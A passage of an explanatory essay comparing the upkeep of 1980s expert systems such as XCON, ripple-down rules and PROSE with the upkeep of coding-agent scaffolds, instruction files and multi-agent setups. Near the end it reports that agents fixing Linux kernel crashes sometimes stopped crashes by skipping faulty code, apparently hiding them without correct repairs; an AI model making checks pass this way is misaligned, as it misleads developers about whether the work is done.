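Coding agents differ in how they combine the supplier's system prompt with the instruction files in a repository. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), an agent called Hermes uses the first such file it finds, whereas Gemini CLI merges files from three places. The same repository can therefore give one agent a single set of instructions and another agent several conflicting sets. The files can also conflict with the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports from tests of Claude Code and Codex that an agent may follow an outdated file instead of the code.

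Developers write instruction files such as AGENTS.md to help agents, but *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that these files had no significant effect on how many tasks agents solved. The study ran four coding agents on 300 established tasks and on 138 new ones from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. Model-generated files reduced success by 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones, while the developers' own files increased it by 2.4% on the new tasks. These differences could easily be due to chance. The model-generated files raised costs by 20–23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

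The agents followed the instructions. They used uv, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Most of the generated files, and eight of the 12 written by developers, contained an overview of the repository, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

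Gloaguen and colleagues counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests, but many instructions have a different purpose. A team that asks for uv wants everybody to use the same program, and the files worked well by that measure. The 138 tasks were also too few to rule out a real gain of two or three points, and all were in Python, which models handle well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists both this study and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) as having null or conflicting results.

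Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to instructions that an agent needs and can't find in the README. Developers mostly edit these files by adding to them, so keeping them that short would take deliberate effort.

### Several agents on one task

Some developers divide a task among several agents, each with its own instructions. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied how such systems fail and sorted the failures into a taxonomy of 14 types called MAST. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each of MAST's three categories, based on more than 200 traces from seven frameworks.

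| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Specification, such as ambiguous prompts or badly defined roles | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% |
| Checking of the finished task | 21.3% |

These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often the systems failed. The shares may be different in the full dataset, which has more than 1,600 traces according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

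Only misalignment between agents is clearly an interaction failure, as when one agent writes dates with the day first and another reads them with the month first. An ambiguous prompt would cause trouble even for an agent working alone.

In an early version of their study, Cemri and colleagues tried defining roles more clearly and coordinating the agents differently, but *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that neither was enough. They also concluded that better models would not be sufficient, though they used much weaker models than today's. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a developer can't use the study's taxonomy to predict from a system's design which of the 14 failures it is most likely to have.

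### How this compares with interacting rules

When two of R1's rules conflicted, a fixed policy favored the more specialized one. A language model will often do something similar. It will probably treat the instructions for committing code as an exception to the general advice about TodoWrite, which may well be what the developers intended. This makes many contradictions harmless. But nobody can predict from a system prompt alone which instruction a model will follow, whereas a knowledge engineer could use R1's rules and policy to work out which rule would fire.

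Agents may also have an equivalent of Wilkins and Ma's sociopathic knowledge bases, since a model sometimes does better with some of its tools than with all of them. Testing every subset to find the best one would be infeasible, because forty tools have about 1.1 trillion subsets, and testing each for one second would take around 35,000 years.

Wilkins and Ma's hardness proof does not apply to agents, however, because no exact formula describes how a model chooses among tools. A developer may not need to find the best subset of tools anyway, because tool search selects a new one for each request.

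For agents, the number of checks per edit (k in the upkeep formula) seems to depend more on how similar the parts are than on how many there are. Eight of Xu and colleagues' setups performed almost as well with 120 extra tools when the system prompt explained how to tell them apart, and most of Mason's blocks were unrelated to one another. Adding a weather service to an agent that handles email should therefore require few checks. Adding a second email service would mean checking every existing tool that sends, searches or deletes mail. The same was probably true of MYCIN's rules for different infections.

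The exceptions are limits that all the parts share, such as the size of the context window or the maximum length of a response. Any new tool can push the total over such a limit, even if it is unlike the others. But the developer can guard against this by checking that one total after each addition, which takes no longer with 400 tools than with 40.

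## Methods for making rule bases easier to maintain

The people who maintain a rule base often can't control how many changes it needs, as XCON's maintainers found. Companies and researchers in the 1980s and early 1990s therefore mostly tried to make each edit easier.

### RIME: a stated purpose for every rule

A computer has to be configured in a sensible order, but OPS, the language of XCON's rules, was poorly suited to specifying a sequence of steps. Developers controlled the order indirectly, through the rules' conditions. *Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) reports that they used "diverse tricks" for this over the years and made some rules serve more than one situation. A maintainer who wanted to change a rule couldn't be sure of its original purpose. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) gives much the same diagnosis.

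Since OPS favors the more specialized rule, a developer could make a rule fire earlier by adding a condition that is always true, such as that the customer has a name. Years later, a maintainer would have to work out whether the rule needed that condition.

In RIME, the language Digital developed for rewriting XCON, developers assign each rule to a "problem space", which corresponds to one subtask. They can also give the problem space a standard method, usually with four steps. If the subtask is choosing a power supply, it might go like this:

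1. Propose: list the power supplies with the right voltage.
2. Eliminate: discard any that don't fit in the cabinet.
3. Apply: add one of the rest to the order.
4. Evaluate: check whether any component still lacks power, then repeat or move on.

Templates limit the kinds of rules developers can write. For example, a maintainer who learns that a new power supply overheats next to a disk drive knows to start by reading the "eliminate" rules for power supplies, where the restriction belongs. This should reduce the number of other rules to check, k in the upkeep formula. Templates also let Digital divide the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialize in part of the product range, as Wright and colleagues describe. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, adds that RIME's editor could generate complex rules from the answers to a few questions.

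There is little evidence of how much easier maintenance became. Soloway and colleagues evaluated RIME's *potential* in 1987, while Digital was still writing the new version of XCON, so they couldn't compare years of maintenance before and after the change. One of them, Judith Bachant, describes RIME in a later chapter (Bachant 1988, *RIME*) as a programming methodology and a step toward a tool for acquiring XCON's knowledge. She thought that people did not yet understand XCON's task well enough to design such a tool, although the program was in daily use. Neumann called RIME a "partial remedy". In 1992 two British researchers, Trevor Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen, referred in passing to "the ever growing team maintaining XCON". That growth would be disappointing if they were well informed, but they gave no figures.

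### Checking rules by program

Maintainers of a rule base with thousands of rules need a better way to find errors than careful reading. Menzies cites a 1977 experiment in which 59 experienced programmers, given unlimited time, found on average five of the 15 errors in a 63-line program.

*Maintenance Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) lists four kinds of defect that an edit can introduce. The table illustrates them with the boiler system. Rule 1 concludes from low pressure that the system is short of water, and rule 2 then produces the advice to top it up.

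| Defect | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant rule | Someone adds a copy of rule 1 with the extra condition that the room is cold | Harmless at first, but if someone lowers rule 1's limit to 0.8 bar, the copy still uses 1 bar |
| Missing rule | Someone deletes rule 1 | No rule can conclude that the system is short of water, so rule 2 never fires |
| Hard contradiction | The rule base gives the minimum pressure as 1 bar in one place and 1.5 bar in another | The two statements can't both be true, whatever the boiler |
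| Soft inconsistency | IF the pressure is below 1 bar THEN the system is short of water; IF the pressure is below 1 bar THEN it is not | Both rules can be true only if the pressure never falls below 1 bar |

The soft inconsistency is the least obvious. It is logically possible that the pressure never falls below 1 bar, so a program can report an error only if its input includes the fact that the pressure sometimes does.

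Adding a rule can cause any of the four defects, so all four checks are needed. After a deletion, Bench-Capon and Coenen check only for redundant and missing rules. They treat a change to a rule as a deletion followed by an addition. Since most maintenance sessions involve several edits, they recommend running every check again at the end of each one.

The programs in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (1992) could not find every defect. The paper says that detecting all inconsistencies may be computationally intractable, but that a maintainer can at least fix those a program finds.

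Checkers also raise false alarms. Menzies reproduces Preece and Shinghal's results for five expert systems in use. All 21 anomalies reported in a system called TAPES were real errors, but only 41 of 92 were in the larger DISPLAN. Most of DISPLAN's false alarms were among its 59 reports of missing rules, of which 17 were real. Some anomalies are intentional. For example, a checker may report a loop of rules meant to repeat a question until the user gives a valid answer. Menzies recommends treating the reports as places that may need a second look. Even for DISPLAN, looking at 92 places was probably much quicker than reading the whole rule base.

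A checker can only report conflicts that someone has defined. In the earlier example of the leaking boiler, topping up the water and switching the boiler off aren't logical opposites, so someone has to record that the system shouldn't recommend both.

Some tools made gaps easier to detect by restricting what people could enter. *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* (Birmingham and Klinker, 1993) compares six of them. One, Salt, produced expert systems for jobs such as configuring elevators. Users could enter only a way to choose a value, a constraint on that value or a fix for a broken constraint. Salt prompted them for fixes for each constraint and checked for gaps and inconsistencies as they entered information. Three of the other tools relied on the user to notice a wrong result. According to Menzies, Salt wrote about 70% of one set of 3,062 rules automatically,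 but developers couldn't easily adapt it to problems that needed a different method.

### Linking rules to the texts behind them

None of these checks would detect an outdated rule. Bench-Capon and Coenen's MAKE project, a collaboration between Liverpool University, the computer company ICL and British Coal, mainly addressed this problem. Their test case was a system to help British Coal's staff assess employees' claims for work-related injuries. British Coal expected up to about 100 relevant changes a year, including court judgments, new regulations, its own policy decisions and changes in medical opinion.

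A rule can be correct and convenient but hard to update when the law changes. One British pension was for people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948, and a separate section of the law set that age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An expert might combine the two sections into a single rule that gives the pension to men born before 5 July 1883 and women born before 5 July 1888. If Parliament then changed the definition of pensionable age, a maintainer searching the rules for that term would not find this one.

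Bench-Capon and Coenen kept the two provisions as separate rules and linked each rule to the text it came from. When a text changed, their "jeopardy tool" placed warning triangles on the linked rules. The maintainer still had to decide what to do about each marked rule, but no longer had to guess which rules to check.

The tool was unfinished in 1992, and the project dealt only with minor changes to the law. Other researchers objected that a useful legal expert system also needs expert judgment about what vague terms mean, and that adding it would destroy the match between rules and texts. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that the organizations they had in mind also wrote this expertise down, as guidance for clerks. Their answer is reasonable for a large employer with manuals, but it wouldn't have helped MYCIN's builders, who had to get their rules by questioning physicians.

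### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney maintained GARVAN-ES1, an expert system for interpreting thyroid tests. Menzies cites their 1989 report that there was "always one further important addition, one more significant and essential change". He uses it as evidence that a rule base may never stop needing changes, even if its subject stops changing. Digital had a different problem, which was a constant stream of new products.

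Compton's group concluded that maintainers should expect to keep correcting rules, and developed ripple-down rules, a method that made corrections safer. To correct an error, a maintainer leaves the existing rules unchanged and adds a new rule as an exception to the one that gave the wrong answer. The program stores the case that prompted the correction. A simplified example shows how this works for the hormone TSH, which is usually high when the thyroid is underactive.

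1. A pathologist writes rule A for a woman with high TSH: IF TSH is high, THEN report a probable underactive thyroid. The program stores her case with the rule.
2. A man with high TSH is already taking thyroid hormone. Rule A gives its usual report, which the pathologist rejects. The program lists the differences between his case and the woman's, such as his sex, his age and his treatment. The pathologist picks the treatment and writes rule B as an exception to A: IF the patient takes thyroid hormone, THEN report that the dose may be too low.
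3. Another patient with high TSH started the treatment two weeks ago. Rule A applies, then its exception B, and the pathologist rejects B's report. This time the program compares the patient with the man from step 2. The pathologist picks the recent start and writes rule C as an exception to B: IF treatment began less than six weeks ago, THEN report that it is too soon to judge the dose.

The program reports the conclusion of the last rule that applied. Rule C has no effect on a patient with normal TSH who started treatment last week, because the program considers C only after A and B have both applied. The pathologist did not need to know about any rule outside this branch.

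The program also prevents rule C from changing the report for the stored case, the man in step 2, because the rule's condition has to distinguish the new patient from him. Rule C could still change the report for other people who correctly received rule B's report. If the pathologist had picked "over 65" in step 3, every older patient who reached rule B would have received the wrong report until someone noticed and added another exception.

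The best-known system built this way is PEIRS, which interprets chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. Pathologists built it without help from knowledge engineers. Menzies reports that it covered about 20% of its field with 99% accuracy, although its developers have also reported 95%. A system with 2,000 rules needed only a few minutes of maintenance a day, while Digital's group for XCON had 12 people when the program had about 1,000 rules.

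The comparison overstates the advantage of ripple-down rules, because PEIRS had an easier task than XCON. Menzies says the method works very well "at least for single classification problems", in which the program only has to choose the right conclusion for each case. XCON had to make hundreds of decisions that depended on one another. When another team used ripple-down rules to set up equipment for chemical analysis, they had to add a layer of control knowledge that they couldn't maintain with the method. Menzies also claimed that ripple-down rules had "never encountered maintenance problems", but he had worked with Compton and was developing extensions to the method.

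He acknowledged several other limits. The method doesn't help when two experts disagree, and it doesn't cover the definitions that rules rely on, such as what counts as "high" TSH. If the laboratory changes that threshold, every rule that uses it changes too. Menzies proposed keeping the old definition for old rules and using the new one only in later rules. This protects the old rules from accidental changes, but if the old threshold was a mistake, they would still use it.

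Local exceptions can also lead to repetition. If "too soon to judge the dose" applies to patients with low TSH as well, a pathologist has to enter it again in another branch. Anyone who later changes six weeks to eight has to find both copies. Menzies describes another approach, borrowed from databases, that stores each piece of knowledge only once. This makes such changes easier, but a mistake in the single copy affects everything that uses it.

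### PROSE: facts instead of steps

Neumann gives an example of an XCON rule. Roughly, if the current step is assigning a power supply, a certain module is in the cabinet, there is room, and no power supply is available, the rule finds one of the right voltage and adds it to the order. The rule includes a fact about which parts need power, but only as an instruction for one step of the job.

Wright and colleagues separated facts from procedure in PROSE, AT&T's system for configuring telephone equipment. They wrote the product knowledge as declarations in a language called C-Classic. For example, one shelf had seven slots, which could hold circuit packs for telephone signals or packs that monitor them. One declaration set the maximum number of circuit packs at seven minus the number of monitoring packs. Another calculated how many circuit packs a given number of lines required.

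A customer might want both the shelf's full capacity of 224 lines and two monitoring packs. With the usual supporting equipment, 224 lines need seven circuit packs, but the monitoring packs leave room for only five. PROSE detects the contradiction and displays an error message, and the user decides which request to drop. The same declarations can generate a configuration from a few requirements or check one that a customer worked out by hand.

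C-Classic also checked the product knowledge itself for contradictions. It found many as soon as someone loaded an edited version, and others during testing. Wright and colleagues compared this checking to programming in a strongly typed language, where the computer rejects a program that tries to add a name to a number. They thought it made frequent changes manageable, and some of their products were changing almost as fast as Digital's. When AT&T made sweeping changes to its first PROSE product, the developers edited only the knowledge base, and the new version reached sales staff, engineers and customer service at the same time.

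But Wright and colleagues did not measure how long changes took, and most of the benefits they list are predictions. Manually prepared orders for that product had taken one to two weeks to reach the factory. PROSE could deliver one "at the push of a button", which shows that the system was useful but not that it was easy to maintain. The knowledge base was only 15% of the code for that product. The rest was conventional software, though developers could reuse most of it for other products.

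Checks for consistency have an obvious limit. If the shelf really had eight slots and every declaration assumed seven, C-Classic would find nothing wrong.

### Maintaining the maintenance knowledge

Most of these remedies add knowledge that can itself go out of date. MAKE's warning triangles depend on links between rules and texts, and if someone adds a rule without a link, the maintainer won't get a warning when the law changes. RIME's templates may not suit a new kind of component. Menzies called this the recursive maintenance problem. If a second knowledge base helps people maintain the first, they may need a third to maintain the second, and so on.

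Testing has the same weakness. A program can generate cases that exercise every rule, but someone still has to supply the right answers. If that person is the expert who wrote the rules, the answers may contain the same mistakes as the rules. In his work on theories of how hormones and nerves interact, Menzies avoided this by using published experimental results.

Maintenance knowledge must itself be maintained, but this regress is harmless if each layer is smaller or less subjective than the one below it. Menzies found only one method shown to meet this condition, ripple-down rules. Its maintenance knowledge is a single procedure that lists the differences between two cases and can be tested by hand.

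### Which remedies work for agents

Tools that specify what type of value each parameter takes already allow checks like PROSE's. If an agent enters a city where the tool requires a number, a program can reject the call. But a call can pass this check and still be wrong, as the train searches in Liu and colleagues' experiment were.

Linking each instruction to its source should also work for agents, because it doesn't require formal rules. A developer can record which policy or piece of code an instruction depends on and have a program flag the instruction when that source changes, though the developer still has to rewrite the instruction.

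RIME's problem spaces resemble the skills that agents load for particular jobs. Skills help a developer find the right text to edit, and control code can enforce the order of important steps. But the model usually selects the skill, so the boundary between jobs is less reliable than in RIME.

Only part of ripple-down rules carries over to agent scaffolds. A developer can save every case that prompted a correction as a regression test, and can save many cases per rule instead of one. But an exception written in English isn't confined to one branch of a rule tree. If a developer adds "don't ask for a receipt when the refund is under $10" to an agent's instructions, that sentence is in the model's context window for every request, so the model might also stop asking for receipts in warranty claims. To confine the exception, the developer would have to write its condition as a formal rule in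 control code, which would add the sentence only for small refunds.

The checks for redundant, missing and contradictory rules depend most on the rules being formal, and they have no reliable equivalent for instructions in English. Mason's search for conflicts in Claude Code's prompt came close to one, but it relied on labels that someone would have to update whenever the prompt changed.

Developers can use a second model to look for contradictions or grade regression tests, but then they also have to maintain that model's instructions and check that it isn't too lenient. In one of the studies Kutomanov cites, the model that acted as judge was too lenient.

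## Why most early commercial expert systems were abandoned

Easier maintenance would have saved the early commercial expert systems only if companies abandoned them because of maintenance. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) reports the best-known evidence, a telephone survey of an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalog. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse, while about a third were still thriving. If the rate was steady, roughly one in five of the remaining systems was lost each year.

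According to Gill, the main reasons so many systems were short-lived seemed to be managerial. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities changed. Gill concluded that missed technical or economic goals did not explain the systems' short lives.

The choice of systems probably affected this result. A system that never worked was unlikely to get into a catalog of commercial applications, so a survey that starts from one will find few technical failures. Some projects did produce nothing usable. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins noted in *Expert systems in UK business*, an update of a 1984 report, that some famous names in the field had yet to deliver a system into business use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, but it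 relied on publications, and companies seldom publish papers about systems that don't work.

The reasons owners give by phone are also open to interpretation. A manager who stops paying for a system because it has become awkward to update may well call that a change of priorities.

### What lasted at Nokia

In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) describe eight systems that Nokia's research center developed from 1986 to 1990. They had worked on these systems themselves.

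| System | Job | Status in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing boiler plants for the paper industry | In use, sold by a spin-off company |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the interface in use |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Sold by another company from 1992, possibly still in use |
| DXLib | Finding information in technical documents | In use |
| MATIAS | Analyzing loan applications | Possibly still in use |
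| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Ended about 1997 |
| CabCon | Configuring cables | Trial use ended in 1996 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | Ended about 1992 |

Five of the eight systems may still have been in use in some form after at least 12 years. This is a better record than Gill found, but Nurminen and colleagues had picked their most influential and widely used systems. They counted all eight as successes, even CabCon, which never got much beyond experimental use.

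When part of an expert system survived, it was often a part that did not contain the experts' knowledge. RFT had three components: a graphical interface for drawing circuits, a layer of rules that translated the drawings for several design programs, and a set of design rules collected from experienced engineers. The design rules were meant to share the experts' knowledge with less experienced engineers and those at other sites. A prototype was fairly easy to build, but keeping the design rules up to date became a problem. Automatic design was also too inflexible, because engineers change their goals as they work. The translation layer worked in pilot cases but confused users by hiding too much detail. Nokia rewrote the graphical interface for Windows, and engineers were still using it with a circuit simulator in 2002.

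Nokia Planner could schedule a project automatically, but most users preferred to move activities by hand. Nurminen and colleagues report a similar pattern in almost all the systems. The developers began with ambitious plans for automation, then cut the advanced AI modules and came to rely mostly on conventional software.

MATIAS, which handled farming loans for the Finnish bank OKO, is the main exception. It contained a few thousand if-then rules, and Nurminen and colleagues say it was hard to test and maintain, as large rule bases usually are. Yet it was the only one of the eight to use if-then rules successfully in regular work, and it may have lasted more than 15 years. Most of its knowledge came from written loan policies and regulations, and bank staff who weren't experts in farming loans could use its answers directly. So a heavy maintenance burden didn't necessarily lead a company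 to abandon a system, as Digital's years of work on XCON also suggest.

### Forty rules at Mary Kay

A much smaller system failed even though it should have been easy to maintain. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes a program that chose packaging for new products at Mary Kay Cosmetics and estimated their cost. Graduate students at the University of North Texas built a prototype as a class project, then a working version for $11,000. One member of the packaging team had expected the program to need about 500 rules, but it needed just over 40.

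The system shortened the packaging decision by about four weeks, and nobody reported a packaging flaw in any product developed with it. The team had planned to use it only as an aid, but the director of package development was soon running it himself, and the others met only to approve its recommendations.

Then the director left and nobody took over his role. Mary Kay had not asked the university to train an employee, and it had lost touch with both the university and Neuron Data, the supplier of the software that ran the rules. Its IT department had played little or no part in the project. When the team needed new rules, nobody at the company knew how to add them. The team stopped using the system and went back to its old way of working.

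Mary Kay lacked a person who knew the software and a manager willing to pay for one. The amount of work can't have been the obstacle. With the invented figures used earlier for the upkeep formula, 40 rules need about 118 hours of work a year, or three weeks of one person's time, even if every edit involves checking all 39 other rules.

### Heavy maintenance or poor management

A failed handover like this one can be blamed on maintenance, because nobody added new rules, or on management, because nobody hired a maintainer. A competent maintainer would very probably have saved the system at Mary Kay, so RFT's design rules are a better example of a maintenance problem. They were hard to update even for a research group that specialized in such systems. Gill's category of problems in moving from development to maintenance could include both kinds of case.

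Several people who knew the industry stress maintenance. In a 2018 discussion among expert-system pioneers (Computer History Museum, 2020), Paul Harmon, a former newsletter editor, said that a knowledge base handed to another company would be out of date within a year or two. Edward Feigenbaum, who was involved with two of the main vendors, said that Digital spent $2.7 million a year, in 1987 dollars, maintaining its configuration system because its products kept changing. That is only about a ninth of the $25 million a year the system reportedly saved. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former industry analyst puts the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules first among the technical reasons for the industry's failure.

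D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins considered updating a knowledge base a serious responsibility but "far less onerous" than maintaining a large program in COBOL, then the usual language for business software. Nurminen and colleagues, by contrast, thought that knowledge bases cost even more to maintain than ordinary software, because changing a single value in one rule required a thorough understanding of the possible effects.

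Differences in system size may explain much of this disagreement. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins visited about 15 organizations, chosen because they were likely to have interesting experience. Most of the systems in use there were simple and had taken between three person-months and two person-years to build. According to Software Memories, only a few expert systems anywhere had thousands of rules. If so, maintenance work that grew faster than the rule base could have ended only a minority of systems. However, Gill studied important systems, which may have been larger than average.

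Gill blames management, as do Vedder and colleagues. Their explanation fits the small systems better, and it also covers cases in which nothing was wrong with the rules. Nokia, for example, stopped using DXCON when its fixed telephone exchange business shrank. But management and maintenance are hard to separate completely. Nurminen and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which Millett and Powell identified "insufficient resources for maintenance" as a main cause of failure, and companies are more likely to provide too few resources when maintenance is expensive.

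### Expensive machines and optimistic forecasts

Another explanation applies mainly to the vendors of expert-system tools. Some of the best-known tools used the programming language Lisp and ran on special workstations. Fritz Kunze, founder of the Lisp supplier Franz Inc., recalled in another session of the 2018 meeting (Computer History Museum, *AI*, 2018) that these machines sold for about $100,000, which was too much for companies trying to sell software to run on them. RFT had this problem, and Nurminen and colleagues give it as one reason the complete system never had many users.

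Many expert systems never needed a Lisp workstation. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that British businesses mostly used expert-system software for personal computers. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), an issue of the newsletter that Harmon edited, estimated that Lisp workstations made up about 20% of U.S. expert-system hardware. Nokia's developers moved several systems from Lisp to ordinary languages and computers, and found this fairly straightforward once they knew what users needed. Harmon pointed out in 2018 that the market for PC tools faded at about the same time as the market for tools on large computers. Expensive hardware is therefore a good explanation for the Lisp vendors' difficulties but a poor one for most of the systems that Gill's respondents stopped using.

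Optimistic forecasts also did more to hurt vendors than to end working systems. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reproduces a 1985 forecast of the AI market, evidently in millions of dollars. It put total sales for 1990 at 4,245, which is probably the $4 billion prediction that Gill says was too high by an order of magnitude. Expert systems made up only 810 of that, and their forecast for 1989 was 570. The Cutter newsletter estimated that US tool vendors earned about $105 million in 1989, including consulting. The two figures may not cover the same sales, but the forecast seems to have been about five times too high.

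Brad Allen, who had worked for the vendor Inference, said at the 2018 meeting that government money had given companies like his a distorted view of demand. Soon after releasing its first product, Inference was selling a million dollars' worth a month. But the buyers were early adopters, who then decided that the tools were too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

Tool sales were also still growing while Gill's systems were going out of use, according to the newsletter's figures. Vendors' income rose from about $88 million in 1988 to $105 million in 1989, and the newsletter announced that the "AI winter" was over. Its numbers are rough, and its total for 1990 is $10 million less than the sum of the figures that make it up. If the trend is right, companies were abandoning their first expert systems while others, or perhaps the same ones, were buying tools to build more. A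 general loss of interest therefore can't explain why all the early systems were abandoned.

People at the 2018 meeting gave further explanations for the vendors' decline. Feigenbaum thought the companies could not attract first-rate executives. Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference, thought the tools were too hard to use, and said that customers began by turning off the advanced features. Harmon thought there had never been enough demand for large expert systems. When the moderator asked whether the others agreed with Harmon, Lenat replied, "I don't think anybody here is going to agree." Many of the participants had founded or worked for these companies, so they had some reason to blame poor execution rather than the product.

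### What became of the rules

Much of the technology survived as business rules software. According to Harmon, the remaining vendors spent much of the 1990s looking for a new market before they found this one. Banks, government agencies and other organizations took procedures from their manuals, wrote them as if-then rules and used an inference engine to apply them. Harmon had heard that Wells Fargo had a team of 300 people working on rules. Makers of business process management software later bought several of these vendors, and Harmon said in 2018 that such software still included rule engines.

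Neuron Data's software ran Mary Kay's rules. Gaines reports that the company became Blaze Software and used its expert-system technology for business rules. It later became part of Fair Isaac, according to Software Memories.

Harmon said that business rules were easy to collect because a rulebook already stated them. They were probably also easier to maintain, since an organization that depends on a rulebook usually has someone whose job is to revise it. This was also true of the loan regulations in MATIAS, but not of the design rules that RFT's developers had collected from senior engineers.

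Rules also became part of ordinary software. Feigenbaum recalled that people from the database company Oracle attended a tutorial in the mid-1980s and decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could build the technique into their own product. Gaines argues that people commonly stop calling a technique "artificial intelligence" once they understand it. Some companies that gave up an expert system may therefore have kept using similar rules in another program, and a count of abandoned systems would not show this.

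### When an agent's developer leaves

It is too early to repeat Gill's survey for today's agents, because even the first agents to use MCP won't have a five-year record until late 2029. The decline in working MCP servers described earlier applies to tools rather than agents, and many of those servers may have been personal experiments.

A count of canceled agent projects would also be hard to compare with Gill's results, because it would include pilots that never worked. Consultancies' forecasts of cancellations are even weaker evidence. The 1985 forecast of expert system sales was wrong by a factor of about five, and sales are easier to define than failed projects.

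The Mary Kay case is a more useful guide, because a company could easily make the same mistakes with an agent. A manager pays a contractor to build one, the staff come to rely on it, and then the only person who understands it leaves. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins had already warned that expert-system projects could depend too heavily on a single departmental manager. Building a simple agent now takes less specialized skill than building an expert system did, so more agents will probably come from departments with no plan for maintaining them.

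Mary Kay needed someone who knew Neuron Data's software, whereas the new owner of an agent would only need someone who can write clear English to edit its instructions. It would be harder to know which instructions still matter. If the first developer added a sentence to correct a fault in an older model without explaining why, the new owner can't tell whether it is safe to delete. Saved test cases would help, because they record what the developer considered a good answer.

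An agent without an owner is less stable than an expert system without one. Mary Kay's rules would have given the same recommendation for the same product for as long as the computer worked. An agent will stop working when the supplier shuts down its model, but that failure is obvious. If someone rewrites the description of a tool it uses, the agent may keep running with worse results. It may also still have access to the company's email or customer records when nobody is responsible for checking what it does.

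The harm from losing a system also depends on who can still do the job without it. Mary Kay's packaging team could return to its old meetings because its members still knew how to choose a package. Gaines describes an expert system at the drug company Eli Lilly that took over the monitoring of fermentation tanks and saved one specialist 40 hours a month. The specialist took early retirement in 1993, as did many of the plant's other experienced staff. If nobody had been able to maintain the system after that, Lilly would have found it much harder than Mary Kay did to go back to manual work.

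## Whether stronger models reduce the need for hand-written scaffolding

Agents depend less on hand-written rules than expert systems did, which weakens the comparison between them. Everything MYCIN could conclude about *Pseudomonas* came from its rules, so deleting a rule removed part of its competence. A coding agent gets most of its competence from the model, which can write and debug programs without help from the scaffold's developer. If many scaffold parts only compensate for the model's weaknesses, developers can delete them as models improve and will have less to maintain each year.

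Models are improving quickly. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so a year-old scaffold was written for models that could only manage tasks a tenth as long.

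### Agents with almost no scaffold

mini-SWE-agent is about as simple as a scaffold can be. The model writes a command for the computer's command line, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model finishes. The team behind SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix problems reported in real software, runs every model in mini-SWE-agent when it wants to compare models rather than scaffolds.

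*mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench's human-checked tasks this way. In late 2024 the best result by any agent was 49%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a command line and a text editor, according to *Agent Harness Design* (Anthropic, 2026). So the score rose by half without a more elaborate scaffold. Newer models may have seen the older problems in training, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) points out, and this may explain some of the rise.

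Testing several scaffolds with the same model avoids this difficulty. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 534 bugs that crash the Linux kernel. They ran it three times in mini-SWE-agent and in two fuller scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Crashes stopped | Patches equivalent to the developers' own |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 75.0% | 15.3% |
| SWE-agent | 72.5% | 15.9% |
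| OpenHands | 72.9% | 14.7% |

The share of correct repairs is between the figures in the two columns, because a patch can stop a crash by skipping the faulty code, and one that differs from the developers' patch may still be correct.

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, with a spending limit of $5.60 per bug, Gemini 3 Flash stopped 48.6% of the crashes and Gemini 3 Pro 70.2%. A tool that builds the altered kernel, runs it and reports whether it still crashes also mattered more than the choice of scaffold. All three scaffolds had this tool, and without it mini-SWE-agent stopped only 58.1% of the crashes. However, the share of equivalent patches hardly changed, so the tool may partly have helped the agent hide crashes. A better model might need fewer test runs but would still need a tool to run them.

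Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, tested agents on 82 tasks that imitate the work of a research intern. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 68.3% of them in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, 64.6% in Hermes Agent and 62.2% in Claude Code. The paper suggests that minimal scaffolds can beat complex ones because they distract the model less. But the highest and lowest scores differ by only five tasks, which is better evidence that the minimal scaffold did about as well as the others than that it did better.

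Dan and colleagues ran a larger comparison of three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Pi and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the share of all tasks solved, with the number solved out of the 51 hardest in brackets.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
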